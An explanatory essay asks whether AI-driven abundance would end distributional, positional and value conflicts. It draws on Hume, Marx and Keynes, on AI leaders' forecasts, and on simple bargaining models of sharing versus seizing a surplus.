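# AI abundance and value conflict: would advanced AI make hard tradeoffs obsolete?

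## What it would mean for abundance to end a tradeoff

In debates about artificial intelligence, abundance means a state in which AI and robots make most goods and services so cheap that nearly everyone can have plenty of them. These debates are usually about transformative AI, which would change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A few developers and investors expect it to produce so much wealth, science and health that people will no longer need to fight over shares or choose between progress and safety. Many more make this claim with conditions. Critics answer that past growth changed what people fought over without ending the conflict, and that AI puts new things at stake. Philosophers and economists argued about a version of this question long before computers existed, and much of the disagreement is about what "ending a tradeoff" means.

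### A town with 10 to spend, and then 1,000

People face a tradeoff when they can get more of one thing they value only by giving up some of another. Suppose a town has a budget of 10, and clinics and parks cost 1 each. It can build 10 clinics and no parks, 6 clinics and 4 parks, or any other combination that adds up to 10, but each extra clinic means one fewer park. Economists call these combinations the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no party or value can gain unless another loses.

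Now suppose the town has only 5 clinics and 3 parks, because a bad contract wastes 2 of its 10 units of budget. The town is inside the frontier, and its distance from the frontier is its slack, within which everyone can still gain. If the council fixes the contract, the people who want clinics and the people who want parks can both get more of what they want.

Then the budget becomes 1,000. The frontier moves out a hundredfold, but building another clinic still means building one fewer park. The choice could nonetheless stop mattering in three ways.

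The residents might reach satiation, the point beyond which more of a thing adds little or nothing for the person who has it. If nobody in town has a use for more than 40 clinics or 60 parks, then 100 pays for everything anyone wants and the other 900 can go unspent.

Or somebody might invent a technique that supplies both goods at once. Say an architect works out how to put a clinic underneath a park for the price of one. The town can now have 10 of each on its old budget of 10, without getting any richer. (It still has to choose between clinic-parks and schools.)

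The last possibility is that slack lets both rise for a time. When the 1,000 arrives, the town still has only its old handful of clinics and parks, so it can add to both for a good while before more of one means less of the other.

A larger budget does none of this by itself. Whether wants run out depends on the residents, and the new technique depends on the architect. Slack comes closest, since new money does create room, but only until the money is spent. Once a council allocates the whole 1,000, it is back on the frontier and has had to choose a point there.

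How much that choice matters depends on how fast people's wants taper off. Suppose a nurse would put 80% of any budget into clinics and a gardener would put 80% into parks. Suppose doubling the number of clinics always adds the same amount to a resident's satisfaction, whether from 2 to 4 or from 200 to 400, and likewise for parks. With c clinics and p parks, the nurse's satisfaction is 0.8 ln c + 0.2 ln p, and the gardener's is the same with the weights swapped. If the gardener wins the vote, the nurse's satisfaction is 0.6 × ln 4, or about 0.83, lower than if she had won. The size of the budget cancels out, so she loses as much with a budget of 1,000 as with a budget of 10. She would be equally content with a budget of 435 divided her way and one of 1,000 divided the gardener's way.

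She is also far better off losing the vote in the rich town, with 200 clinics and 800 parks, than she was winning it in the poor one, with 8 clinics and 2 parks. I suspect people who look only at the vote forget this too easily. If wants taper faster than in this example, the stakes of the vote shrink as the budget grows, but they reach zero only where wants run out.

### Four disputes that the claim might cover

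The quarrel over clinics and parks is a distributional conflict, a dispute over who gets how much. A larger total helps most clearly in this kind of conflict, because each side can end up with more than it had before.

Disputes over rank and power work differently. The town has one mayor and one house at the top of the hill, and even a budget of 1,000 can't provide a second mayor. Such contests are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly another's loss. Economists call the house a positional good because its value depends on others having less of it. If residents become richer, they will mostly just bid more for it.

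A value conflict is a dispute over what is worth having or what should be permitted, and it may persist when everyone has plenty. Suppose the town's clinics could offer assisted dying, but some residents think it deeply wrong. Building a separate clinic for each side would satisfy the supporters but not the opponents, who want nobody to do it anywhere. A town too poor to have a clinic would never have had this argument, so wealth can cause a value conflict as well as fail to end one.

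Speed and safety can also conflict. A clinic that opens before its fire inspection treats patients sooner but puts them at greater risk from a fire. More money can pay for more inspectors, but it can't necessarily shorten a test that has to run for a year. AI developers face a similar choice when they decide how long to test a system before releasing it.

Succeeding at one of these does not mean succeeding at the others, because a different thing is scarce in each. A resident who has enough bread may still want to be mayor. The architect's clinic-park does not settle the question of assisted dying, and extra money in the budget does not add time before the opening.

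In social science, *Competition and dissensus* (Aubert, 1963) treated conflicts of interest and disagreements about values as separate types of conflict. *Conflict of interest and value dissensus* (Druckman and Zechmeister, 1973) defined a conflict of interest as a discrepancy between two parties' preferences for distributing a scarce resource. On that definition, there is nothing left to dispute once the resource stops being scarce, but abundance does not by itself end a disagreement about values.

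Real quarrels often involve both distribution and values, though. Druckman and Zechmeister propose that a conflict grows more intense when the parties explicitly base their positions on distribution on a disagreement about values, and less intense when loyalties cut across the two camps. If they are right, a nurse who regards health care as a right will fight harder over the budget than one who just prefers clinics. Abundance might calm such a fight by removing one reason for it, but the first nurse and the gardener would still disagree about rights.

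### From Hume to Silicon Valley

David Hume made the purest version of the claim in *Of Justice* (1751), before industrial growth. He imagined a world in which nature gives every person whatever the most voracious appetite could want. He argued that nobody there would have thought of property, because there is no reason to call a thing mine if I can pick up another just as good when someone takes it. He pointed out that people leave air and water in common, and that they treat land the same way in fertile countries with few inhabitants.

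Hume stipulates that everyone's material wants are satisfied, which makes property pointless. He seems to have seen that ending other conflicts requires a further assumption. He noted that the poets' golden age had rivers of wine and milk, but that its chief advantage was the absence of avarice, ambition and cruelty, which the poets had to stipulate separately from the abundance.

Most people associate this idea with Karl Marx, who qualified it more than his slogan suggests. His *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), a commentary on a draft programme for the German workers' party, describes an early phase of communism in which workers receive certificates for the hours they work and exchange them for goods that took as much labour to make. Marx thought this rule was equal on paper but unequal in effect, since some workers are stronger or have more children to feed than others. He believed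 society could adopt the rule "from each according to his ability, to each according to his needs" only in a higher phase.

Abundance is one of several conditions Marx set for the higher phase of communist society. People must also have escaped their subordination to the division of labour and come to want work for its own sake, in a society that already owns its means of production in common. He thought it a mistake to put the main stress on distribution, because who gets the consumer goods depends on who owns the land and the machines. Applied to AI, his argument would mean asking who owns the machines before asking how much they produce.

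During the Depression, John Maynard Keynes (1930) made a forecast that economists still argue about. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher within a century. The "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, would then be solved, or at least within sight of being solved. He thought people would still want a little work to keep them content, and suggested three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

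Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, and relative ones, which we feel only if satisfying them lifts us above our neighbours. He expected people to satisfy their absolute needs but conceded that the relative ones "may indeed be insatiable". He also assumed no important wars and no important increase in population, and he listed avoiding "wars and civil dissensions" among the things that would govern the pace of progress. Peace is therefore partly a cause of plenty in his account, so his forecast alone can't support the argument that plenty will bring peace.

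Keynes's prediction about output has held up well. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, found that real GDP per person in the United Kingdom in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level. That was already within Keynes's range, even though the UK had grown more slowly than most other advanced economies.

Keynes was badly wrong about working hours. He expected a fifteen-hour week, which comes to 780 hours a year. That would have cut British men's working time by more than two thirds from its 1931 average of about 2,500 hours. By 2011 they still averaged 1,840 hours, a fall of a little over a quarter.

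Crafts counts hours over a whole lifetime. A 20-year-old man could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 in 2011. Expected lifetime hours away from paid work, including both leisure and housework, rose by 58%. Crafts estimates that Keynes's forecast, combined with what experts of the 1930s believed about life expectancy, would have implied 53%. Leisure alone rose by 42%, less than the roughly 56% implied, because men now do much more housework. The split between leisure and housework depends on what Crafts calls an educated guess about how much housework men did in 1931, but leisure also falls short under his other guesses. He also argues that the long retirement helps explain the long working week, since people have to save for it.

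The economists Gary Becker and Luis Rayo offer another explanation in a chapter quoted by Econlib. They stress that higher pay lets people afford more time off but also makes each hour off more expensive in lost earnings. They think Keynes was misled by watching British gentlemen, who lived on rents and so gave up no wages when they took time off. If AI made people rich through payments unconnected to work, those gentlemen might be a better guide to how much people would work than they were in 1930.

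Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* instead blames distribution, because the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. That timing doesn't fit British men very well. In the figures Crafts uses, their yearly hours fell by about 11% between 1981 and 2011, close to the 12% fall over the previous three decades. Unequal gains may still explain why hours didn't fall faster.

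All of these explanations allow that people in 2011 wanted different things from people in 1931. Some economists hold that new goods created new wants, or that households kept spending to match their neighbours. This would be like the town in the example getting its larger budget and then finding more things to build.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to make cognition, now scarce, abundant. *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (2026), an essay on artificial general intelligence, quotes their slogans, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and "intelligence too cheap to meter". It likens them to the hopes of early internet enthusiasts such as Stewart Brand and John Perry Barlow, who expected cheap information to democratise knowledge.

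John Cassidy took up the new usage in The New Yorker in January 2026. His essay, as summarised on a university course site (Writing, Rhetoric, and AI's *The Dangerous Paradox of A.I. Abundance* (2026)), notes that technology leaders and investors present AI as a path to greater productivity and revenue, and contrasts this with its possible effects on workers. If AI can replace human labour, it could cut jobs and wages and concentrate income among corporations. Economists would record that as a fall in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. The paradox in Cassidy's title is that AI could make a society much richer while leaving many of its people with less to spend.

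## The developers' case: wealth, science and health for everyone

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, answers Cassidy's paradox by saying that people won't need money. "Money won't matter in 2036," he told The Economist in July 2026. No other prominent developer goes quite that far. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expect comparable feats from AI, but they attach conditions, which become more demanding in roughly that order.

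### A world without money

Musk reasons from supply and demand, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia* (2026). People want money to buy food, housing, transport and entertainment. Once robots and AI produce more of these than anyone can consume, at almost no cost, he argues, there will be nothing left for money to ration. Hume made the same argument about property, with a generous nature in place of robots, and both arguments assume that people's wants can be fully satisfied.

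Most people get their money from wages, though, and Musk expects machines to take over most jobs. In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* (2026), he proposes that governments "issue people cheques". Handing out new money normally risks inflation, but Musk thinks machines will produce goods so fast that falling prices will be the bigger problem.

Suppose an economy produces 100 loaves of bread a year and people spend $100 on them, so a loaf costs $1. Robots then raise output to 1,000 loaves. If people still spend only $100, the price drops to 10 cents, and the government could hand out another $900 before a loaf cost $1 again. So Musk is right that a government in this position could afford to be generous. But people would still pay for bread, and someone would still have to decide who gets the $900. Money would stop mattering only if nobody wanted more bread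 or anything else that was still scarce.

Musk calls the result universal high income, meaning payments to everyone that are large enough for a high standard of living and are funded by machine output. A universal basic income would guarantee only a minimum. At a White House meeting of technology executives with Donald Trump on 29 September 2026, Musk called an "age of abundance" the most likely long-term outcome, according to Gulf News' *Musk argues AI revolution will transform work* (2026). He added that robots and superintelligence could give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone in the room was getting.

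In July he told The Economist that he expected human work to become "optional". In Washington in September he was more cautious about jobs. He compared AI to the electronic computer, which replaced whole buildings of people who did sums for a living, and suggested that demand for human labour could stay strong during the transition.

Musk's own fortune makes his position awkward. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’*, reported his prediction on the day SpaceX's stock market listing made him the world's first trillionaire. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had asked him how money could be losing its worth while he accumulated so much of it. According to IBTimes UK, Musk accepted the paradox and replied that his fortune was ownership of companies, not cash.

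That reply implies that people could have all the goods they want and still compete over who decides where the rockets go. Musk holds over 80% of the voting shares in SpaceX, and he told The Economist that he wants this control so that the company will pursue a colony on Mars even at the expense of short-term profits. In *The billionaire who did away with money*, a Marxist commentary on the interview, Bellofiore and Vertova (2026) find it bleakly funny that the richest man in the world thinks money will soon be irrelevant while explaining why wealth still matters as command over the future.

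Although he makes the most sweeping claim about abundance, he doesn't expect it to bring peace either. In the same interview he predicted that Britain would be in a civil war within 20 years, which could be a decade after money stops mattering. He blames the arrival of people whose ideas he considers "antithetical to Western beliefs". The Economist couldn't see how this fits with his AI utopianism. There is little reason to trust the prediction of war, but it is compatible with his forecast of abundance if abundance settles only disputes about goods, because the war he imagines is about values.

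### Science that changes the game

Unlike Musk, who starts from consumer goods, Hassabis starts from scientific discovery. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*, reports that Hassabis expects "radical abundance" and a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, after a turbulent transition. In his view, AI would personalise treatments, cure major diseases and find the materials for fusion or much better solar power.

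Hassabis's proof of concept is AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Over 3 million researchers use the results. Isomorphic Labs, a Google spin-off, now applies the method to drugs. Hassabis believes that moving drug discovery from the lab to computer simulation could make it 1,000 times more efficient. As of February 2026, the company's cancer drugs were still in preclinical trials, and it hoped to begin testing in people by the end of the year. Finding molecules faster doesn't by itself shorten human trials.

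In the example of the town with its clinics and parks, Hassabis is promising the architect who finds a way to supply two goods for the price of one. In a June 2025 interview with WIRED, he also expressed a larger hope, that radical abundance would shift society's mindset to "non-zero sum". His interviewer objected that the rich world already has plenty and shares it badly. Hassabis agreed that people are poor at cooperating, because it requires sacrifices, but said abundance would make fewer sacrifices necessary. For example, he said, desalination could supply plenty of fresh water if clean energy were cheap enough.

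This answers only part of the objection. If people refuse to fix a problem because the fix is expensive, a cheaper fix may well persuade them. But the interviewer was complaining about wealth that rich countries already have and could share today at modest cost. More wealth helps with that only if people also become more willing to share, as Hassabis hopes they will. Hume's poets also had to imagine a change in people, so they left avarice out of their golden age.

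### Getting rich first and choosing later

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman expects people to keep finding new things to want, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, and expectations to rise as quickly as capabilities. He also thinks evolution has hard-wired people to care what others think and do. He counts this as an advantage over AI, since people will go on making things for one another. This concern with other people is also why Keynes thought relative needs might be insatiable.

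He argues that ideas, and the energy to carry them out, have limited human progress for a long time, and he expects both to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With both, and "good governance", people could in theory have anything else. The growth would come from a loop in which people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chip plants and data centres.

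Altman thinks the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of the electricity it uses once machines build the data centres. He says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, so at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for about 29,000 queries. Answers would be practically free at that price, but automating data centre construction would not create more land.

Altman admits that whole classes of jobs will go away, but he expects the world to get richer so fast that people can seriously consider policies that were never possible before. A government whose revenue doubles every few years can compensate the losers without leaving the winners with less than they had before. It still has to decide to do so, which presumably depends on good governance.

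He argues that developers should first solve the alignment problem, by which he means guaranteeing that AI systems act on what "we collectively really want" over the long term. His example of a misaligned system is the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling even when, on reflection, they would rather do something else. Developers should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country hold too much of it.

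That example involves one person with two conflicting wishes. Conflicts between people are harder, and Altman leaves them to "society", which he says should set broad bounds on what users may do with AI. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this dodges the difficult questions. He asks how much freedom an individual user can have if the systems act on what everyone collectively wants, and who settles the clashes. He also sees no reason to expect that those who hold the power will share it voluntarily.

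The journalist Matt Yglesias had wished that Altman would name the new policies he had in mind. Mowshowitz thinks Altman's silence is sensible, because anyone who takes a side when sacred values conflict invites attack, and the attack is far worse if the public can't yet see that the choice is unavoidable. A reader who commented on the post also sympathised, but complained that Altman writes as though no such choices exist. This complaint seems fair on values but less fair on distribution, since Altman at least names concentration as something to prevent.

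### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the most detailed version of the optimistic case and the one with the most caveats. It describes what could happen "if everything goes right" in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. Amodei defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that can each work independently for days or weeks.

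He first asks how useful additional intelligence is. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he thinks intelligence has similar limits. Cells grow at their own pace, physicists lack the data to choose between their theories, and no one can reliably predict chaotic systems. People also have laws and habits that an AI ought to respect. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, but not around the laws of physics.

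Amodei is most confident about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in the field. One of his examples is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He infers that talent is often scarcer than laboratory time.

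He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that a hundred years could fit into one, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. He thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to detect any benefit. By contrast, regulators approved the Covid vaccines in nine months.

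The results he lists include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years. He warns that the list will almost certainly be wrong in its details. Hopes on this scale are also why the investor Marc Andreessen argues that delaying AI causes deaths.

Health supports the optimists' case well because one person's cure needn't come at another's expense. Better health could also ease some political disputes. Amodei notes that thousands of American experts argue about how to keep Social Security and Medicare, the public programmes for pensions and older people's health care, from running out of money. A population that stayed healthy and could work for much longer would completely change the programmes' finances. He adds that new problems would no doubt replace the old ones, such as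 who gets access to the treatments.

He is less sure about poverty and inequality, because an economy involves more human obstacles than a laboratory does. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" for incomes is that developing economies grow by 20% a year, but he says this won't happen by default.

People could still disagree about inequality in the dream scenario. Amodei gives output per person as about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Leaving population growth aside, ten years of 20% annual growth would turn $2,000 into about $12,400. If the United States grew by 10% a year, it would reach about $195,000. Americans would go from 37.5 times as rich to about 16 times as rich, but the gap in dollars would grow to about two and a half times its original size. A family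 in sub-Saharan Africa would have much better access to food and medicine, but it might feel further behind if it compared itself with Americans.

Some people may also refuse what AI offers. Amodei calls this the opt-out problem and likens it to the anti-vaccine movement. He fears a cycle in which those least able to make good decisions reject the technologies that would help them decide better, until they form an underclass. He doesn't think coercing them would be ethical. He suspects the problem will fade, since most people end up adopting technologies they can choose for themselves. But greater supply would not change the minds of those who refuse, because they aren't refusing due to a shortage.

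He is least hopeful about peace. Even if disease, poverty and inequality all fell sharply, he points out, people would still threaten one another. Growth has tended to bring democracy and peace, but he calls the trend very loose and notes that people at the start of the twentieth century thought they had put war behind them. AI can help both sides in a conflict, and it seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats need. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace in the way he expects it to favour health.

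He instead proposes a contest in which a coalition of democracies would secure a lead in AI and military strength, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. The coalition could bargain with the benefits, but the lead would remain zero-sum because only one side can hold it.

Amodei concedes that his vision "embodies values and political choices that not everyone will agree with", but he expects some convergence. He thinks most people accept that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, that it is a short step from there to protecting everyone's children, and that similar steps lead to the rule of law and democracy. He illustrates this with Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich and tolerant civilisation. (Musk has also credited the novels, as a source for universal high income.) This is mostly an argument about persuasion, though. Abundance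 makes it easier to act on a shared intuition, but people on opposite sides of the assisted dying debate could accept every one of Amodei's steps and still disagree.

### What Amodei changed in 2026

Fifteen months later, Amodei published a companion essay about the dangers. Fortune (2026) pointed out that many of its warnings were old, including those about bioweapons, loss of control and job losses. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a review on LessWrong, found the essay entirely consistent with his earlier statements. That is broadly right, but his account of the economy became more pessimistic.

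In 2024, Amodei thought that comparative advantage would keep people in work for a while. Even if AI did everything better, people could still earn a living doing the work where AI's advantage over them was smallest. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he doubts that this offers much protection. If an AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, even a tiny cost of dealing with the person could make the trade not worthwhile. He also repeats a prediction from 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

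Earlier recoveries don't reassure him. When machines took over farm work, farmers could move to factories because the machines did only a small part of what people can do. He argues that AI covers so many mental abilities that it will probably be good at the replacement jobs too. He still expects very fast growth, perhaps 10–20% a year, but now calls it a "double-edged sword".

Amodei also changed his view on wealth. In 2024 he was fairly optimistic that people within rich countries would get access to new treatments, and he set aside inequality of wealth as a harder problem. By 2026 he was worried about a concentration of wealth that would "break society". John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of American GDP, which Amodei equates to $600 billion today, and Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei thought AI could push personal fortunes well into the trillions. Five months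 later the SpaceX listing took Musk past $1.1 trillion on paper.

Amodei's main concern here is political. He argues that democracy depends partly on the economy's need for ordinary people, which gives them leverage over those who govern. If machines did the work, people would lose that leverage, even if their material needs were met. His remedies include progressive taxation and a revival of philanthropy, and he describes his economic measures as ways to gain time.

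He also sets out tradeoffs he had mostly left aside in 2024. Building AI carefully takes time, which may let authoritarian rivals gain on democracies. The tools that defend a democracy against autocrats could help someone impose tyranny at home. An overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could produce a surveillance state. In the same essay, he argued that stopping or substantially slowing the technology was untenable, though eight months later he called for a slower pace. More wealth doesn't obviously relieve any of these tensions, and the money at stake may worsen some of them, since he says it makes even the simplest safety measures hard to put in place.

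### The split among the optimists

Musk's interview with The Economist drew much mockery online in July 2026, but Vinod Khosla, a veteran Silicon Valley investor, largely accepted Musk's forecast that money won't matter in 2036. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reports that Khosla proposed to "modify" the forecast so that it holds "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg reads Khosla as saying that producing abundance and finding the political will to share it fairly are entirely separate problems.

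Altman rejected the forecast. IBTimes UK, which credits the remarks to SME Futures, quotes him saying that money will still matter in ten years and that AI "won't just magically solve wealth inequality". He named the concentration of power and wealth as one of his greatest concerns about AI. He has also become less supportive of cash payments from the state and now prefers some form of collective ownership of the wealth that AI creates.

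Musk and Altman agree that AI will make production much cheaper, but they disagree about what happens next, and Musk's argument leaves out two conditions. Low costs lead to low prices only if producers compete or a government steps in, because a company that owns the only robots can charge far more than it spends. Low prices also help only people who have some income, since someone with no wages or shares can't afford even a 10-cent loaf of bread.

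Musk's cheques would solve the second problem, but a government would have to issue them, and voters or rulers would have to make sure it continued. His plan therefore depends on Khosla's condition. Marx would have recognised Altman's position that the outcome depends on who owns the machines.

All of these men sell AI or invest in it, so their optimism should be treated with some skepticism. The Economist observed that optimism suits Musk's interests, and Amodei said he had talked so little about AI's benefits partly because he feared sounding like a propagandist. Their concessions deserve more weight for the same reason. Altman gains little commercially by warning that his industry may concentrate wealth, but he and Musk are old enemies who have fought each other in court, so he may simply have wanted to disagree with Musk.

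None of the five claims that conflict will end. Hassabis comes closest, with his hope for a less zero-sum mindset. Musk makes the boldest economic claim, but he also forecasts a civil war in the same interview. Almost no prominent AI developer defends the sweeping version of the abundance argument, in which plenty leaves people with nothing to fight about.

| Speaker | Claim | Stated condition | Kind of dispute covered |
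|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Machines make more than anyone can consume, and money is irrelevant by 2036 | Governments issue cheques to people without wages | Who gets consumer goods |
| Khosla | Much the same as Musk | Politics permits the abundance | Who gets consumer goods |
| Hassabis | New medicines, materials and energy bring radical abundance in 10 to 15 years | Society shifts to a non-zero-sum mindset | Scarcities that a discovery can relieve, and perhaps selfishness itself |
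| Altman | Intelligence and energy become abundant in the 2030s | Good governance, with alignment first and wide access after it | Who gets how much, if new policies follow |
| Amodei | AI fits 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 | Societies manage the risks and work deliberately to spread the gains | Access to health and, less confidently, poverty; he expects contests over power to continue |

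## The bargaining argument: a larger surplus makes sharing cheaper than fighting

The most careful version of the optimists' case is that people whose interests clash will usually split a very large surplus, because fighting over it would put too much at risk. This argument predicts only compromise, so it could succeed even if the convergence of values that Amodei hopes for never happens.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the argument in a 2018 talk and a 2024 essay, both titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. A "Paretotopian" outcome is one that a wide range of people would strongly prefer to the present, with almost nobody worse off. Such an outcome can be unequal, and in the talk Drexler imagined billionaires staying on top and building starships while the global poor stayed at the bottom but had orbital spacecraft. He wanted policies that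 the US military, the Communist Party of China, billionaires and the rural poor could all accept.

Suppose two parties each have 1, and growth raises their combined total from 2 to 3. If they split it equally, each has 1.5. If one party grabs 90%, it has 2.7 and the other has 0.3, much less than it started with. But if the total rises to 1,000, a party that grabs 90% still leaves the other with 100, which is 100 times what it started with.

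Drexler measures satisfaction by the logarithm of wealth, as in the example of the nurse and the gardener, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. When the total wealth is 3, an equal split adds 0.41 to a party's satisfaction, and grabbing 90% would add another 0.59. When the total is 1,000, an equal split adds 6.21, and grabbing 90% would still add only another 0.59. The extra gain from grabbing therefore falls from more than the gain from an equal split to less than a tenth of it.

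The reward for greed, though, is still 0.59 at every scale, just as the nurse's loss from a lost vote was the same whatever the town's budget. Drexler concedes this in a footnote and appeals to psychology instead. He says someone who lives on $100,000 a year cares far more about reaching $200,000 than about whether a windfall is $100 million or $200 million. That is plausible. He also argues, independently of this, that greed provokes resistance, so a party that tries to take everything may lose what it would have received by sharing.

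### Sharing or seizing

How much this risk deters a party depends on how much it could lose. Suppose again that two parties each have 1. They can share a new total, Y, equally, or one of them can try to seize all of it and fall back to 1 if it fails. If satisfaction is the logarithm of wealth, sharing is worth ln(Y/2). An attempt to seize everything that succeeds with probability p is worth p ln Y on average, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Seizing is therefore the better choice only if p is greater than 1 − ln 2/ln Y.

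The table gives the chance of success above which seizing pays, for this case and two variations.

| How satisfaction grows with wealth | What the contest gives | Total of 10 | Total of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the logarithm | Everything to the winner; a failed attempt leaves 1 | 70% | 90% |
| In proportion | Everything to the winner; a failed attempt leaves 1 | 44% | 50% |
| By the logarithm | 90% to the winner, 10% to the loser | 73% | 73% |

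Abundance discourages fighting, as optimists hope, when extra resources matter less the more a party has and a failed attack leaves the attacker with 1 unit. If each doubling of resources is equally valuable, winning everything instead of sharing equally always gains the attacker one doubling, whether from 5 to 10 or from 500 to 1,000. A failed attacker loses a little over two doublings in falling from 5 to 1, but nearly nine in falling from 500 to 1. With the larger surplus, an attacker therefore needs to be about 90% sure of winning for the attack to be worthwhile.

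If satisfaction grows in proportion to wealth, the attacker risks 499 to gain 500, which is close to an even bet. A larger total slightly raises the chance of winning that would justify an attack, but never above 50%. A party that thinks it is more likely to win than to lose would attack no matter how rich both could become by sharing.

When the loser keeps a tenth of the total, abundance makes no difference. Moving from 500 to either 900 or 100 is proportionally the same as moving from 5 to either 9 or 1. The 73% threshold comes entirely from people valuing each extra unit less as they have more, and it protects a poor society as much as a rich one. Treating losers generously is humane, but it also makes starting a fight less frightening.

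Abundance favours peace in this example only if each additional unit matters less to the parties than the last, and the loser is left with a fixed minimum however large the total is. Even then, it can't deter a party that is almost certain to win. A total of about 1,000 deters a party with a 90% chance of success, but a 95% chance requires a total of about a million, and a 99% chance requires about 10<sup>30</sup>. Halving the attacker's risk of failure squares the total needed to deter it.

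The surplus also has to arrive in one jump. Suppose the total instead reaches 1,000 through about fifteen rounds of 50% growth, and a party that tries and fails to seize it loses only its gain from the latest round. The threshold would then be 37% in every round, however rich the parties became. Losers in real attempts at conquest usually lose more than that, but the example shows why Drexler insists that decision-makers must face a single choice about a huge expansion. He contrasts this with ordinary growth of around 3.5% a year, under which no one has ever faced such a choice.

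### What a little generosity could buy

A party strong enough to take everything might still decide to share. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) find that very little generosity could be enough. They estimate that if world output grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings, 5% of it would fund a basic income of $40,000 a year and futuristic health care for everyone on Earth.

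They also imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. Whether a poor state gives 0.1% or nothing matters little, because 0.1% of its output is a tiny sum. If the very rich state gave nothing instead of 0.1%, billions of people could be left in poverty, while going from 0.1% to 10% might matter much less. They call the minimum they want "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

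The same reasoning applies to some values. One of their examples is a planner who cares mostly about consumers and only slightly about animals. In a poor economy, she permits factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. Once the economy grows enough, she discourages it because the cost no longer troubles her much. If she didn't care about animals at all, she would never discourage it.

Bostrom and colleagues limit this to values that have some support, no direct opposition, and no rival except other uses of the same resources. Many good causes fit that description, but assisted dying doesn't, because its opponents object to the practice itself rather than to the resources it uses.

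Diminishing returns also give each party a selfish reason to agree to share, provided that nobody yet knows who will be strongest. Suppose a party has an even chance of ending up with 1,000 units of resources or with 1, and its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what it has. It would accept a guaranteed 32 in place of that gamble, so a guaranteed 500 is far better. Bostrom and colleagues propose something like an insurance scheme, in which everyone agrees in advance to redistribute part of the gains. They think power could be spread in a similar way, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives.

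However, agreeing to share works as insurance only while each side thinks it might lose. Once one company or country is clearly ahead, it would no longer have this reason to share, though it might still do so out of conscience or fear.

### When wants keep growing

This argument relies heavily on wants that taper, and how far real wants taper is disputed. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse raise the difficulty that, as people become richer, they satisfy their quickly tapering wants and spend the rest on wants that taper slowly or not at all.

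Some of those remaining wants may be altruistic, because saving the millionth life can matter as much as saving the first. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that selfish wants can also keep growing in proportion to resources. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies as others collect coins, or want more galactic-scale art than a rival has. If they are right, a party's wants could taper off while it is poor but grow in proportion to its resources once it is rich. In the example above, that change would lower its threshold for seizing from 90% to 50% at the point when there was the most to seize.

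They doubt that wealth alone will make people much more altruistic. They put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes the rich will devote most of a vast surplus to the common good, but epsilon-magnanimity would need only a few percent if the economy were large enough and the money went to the right places.

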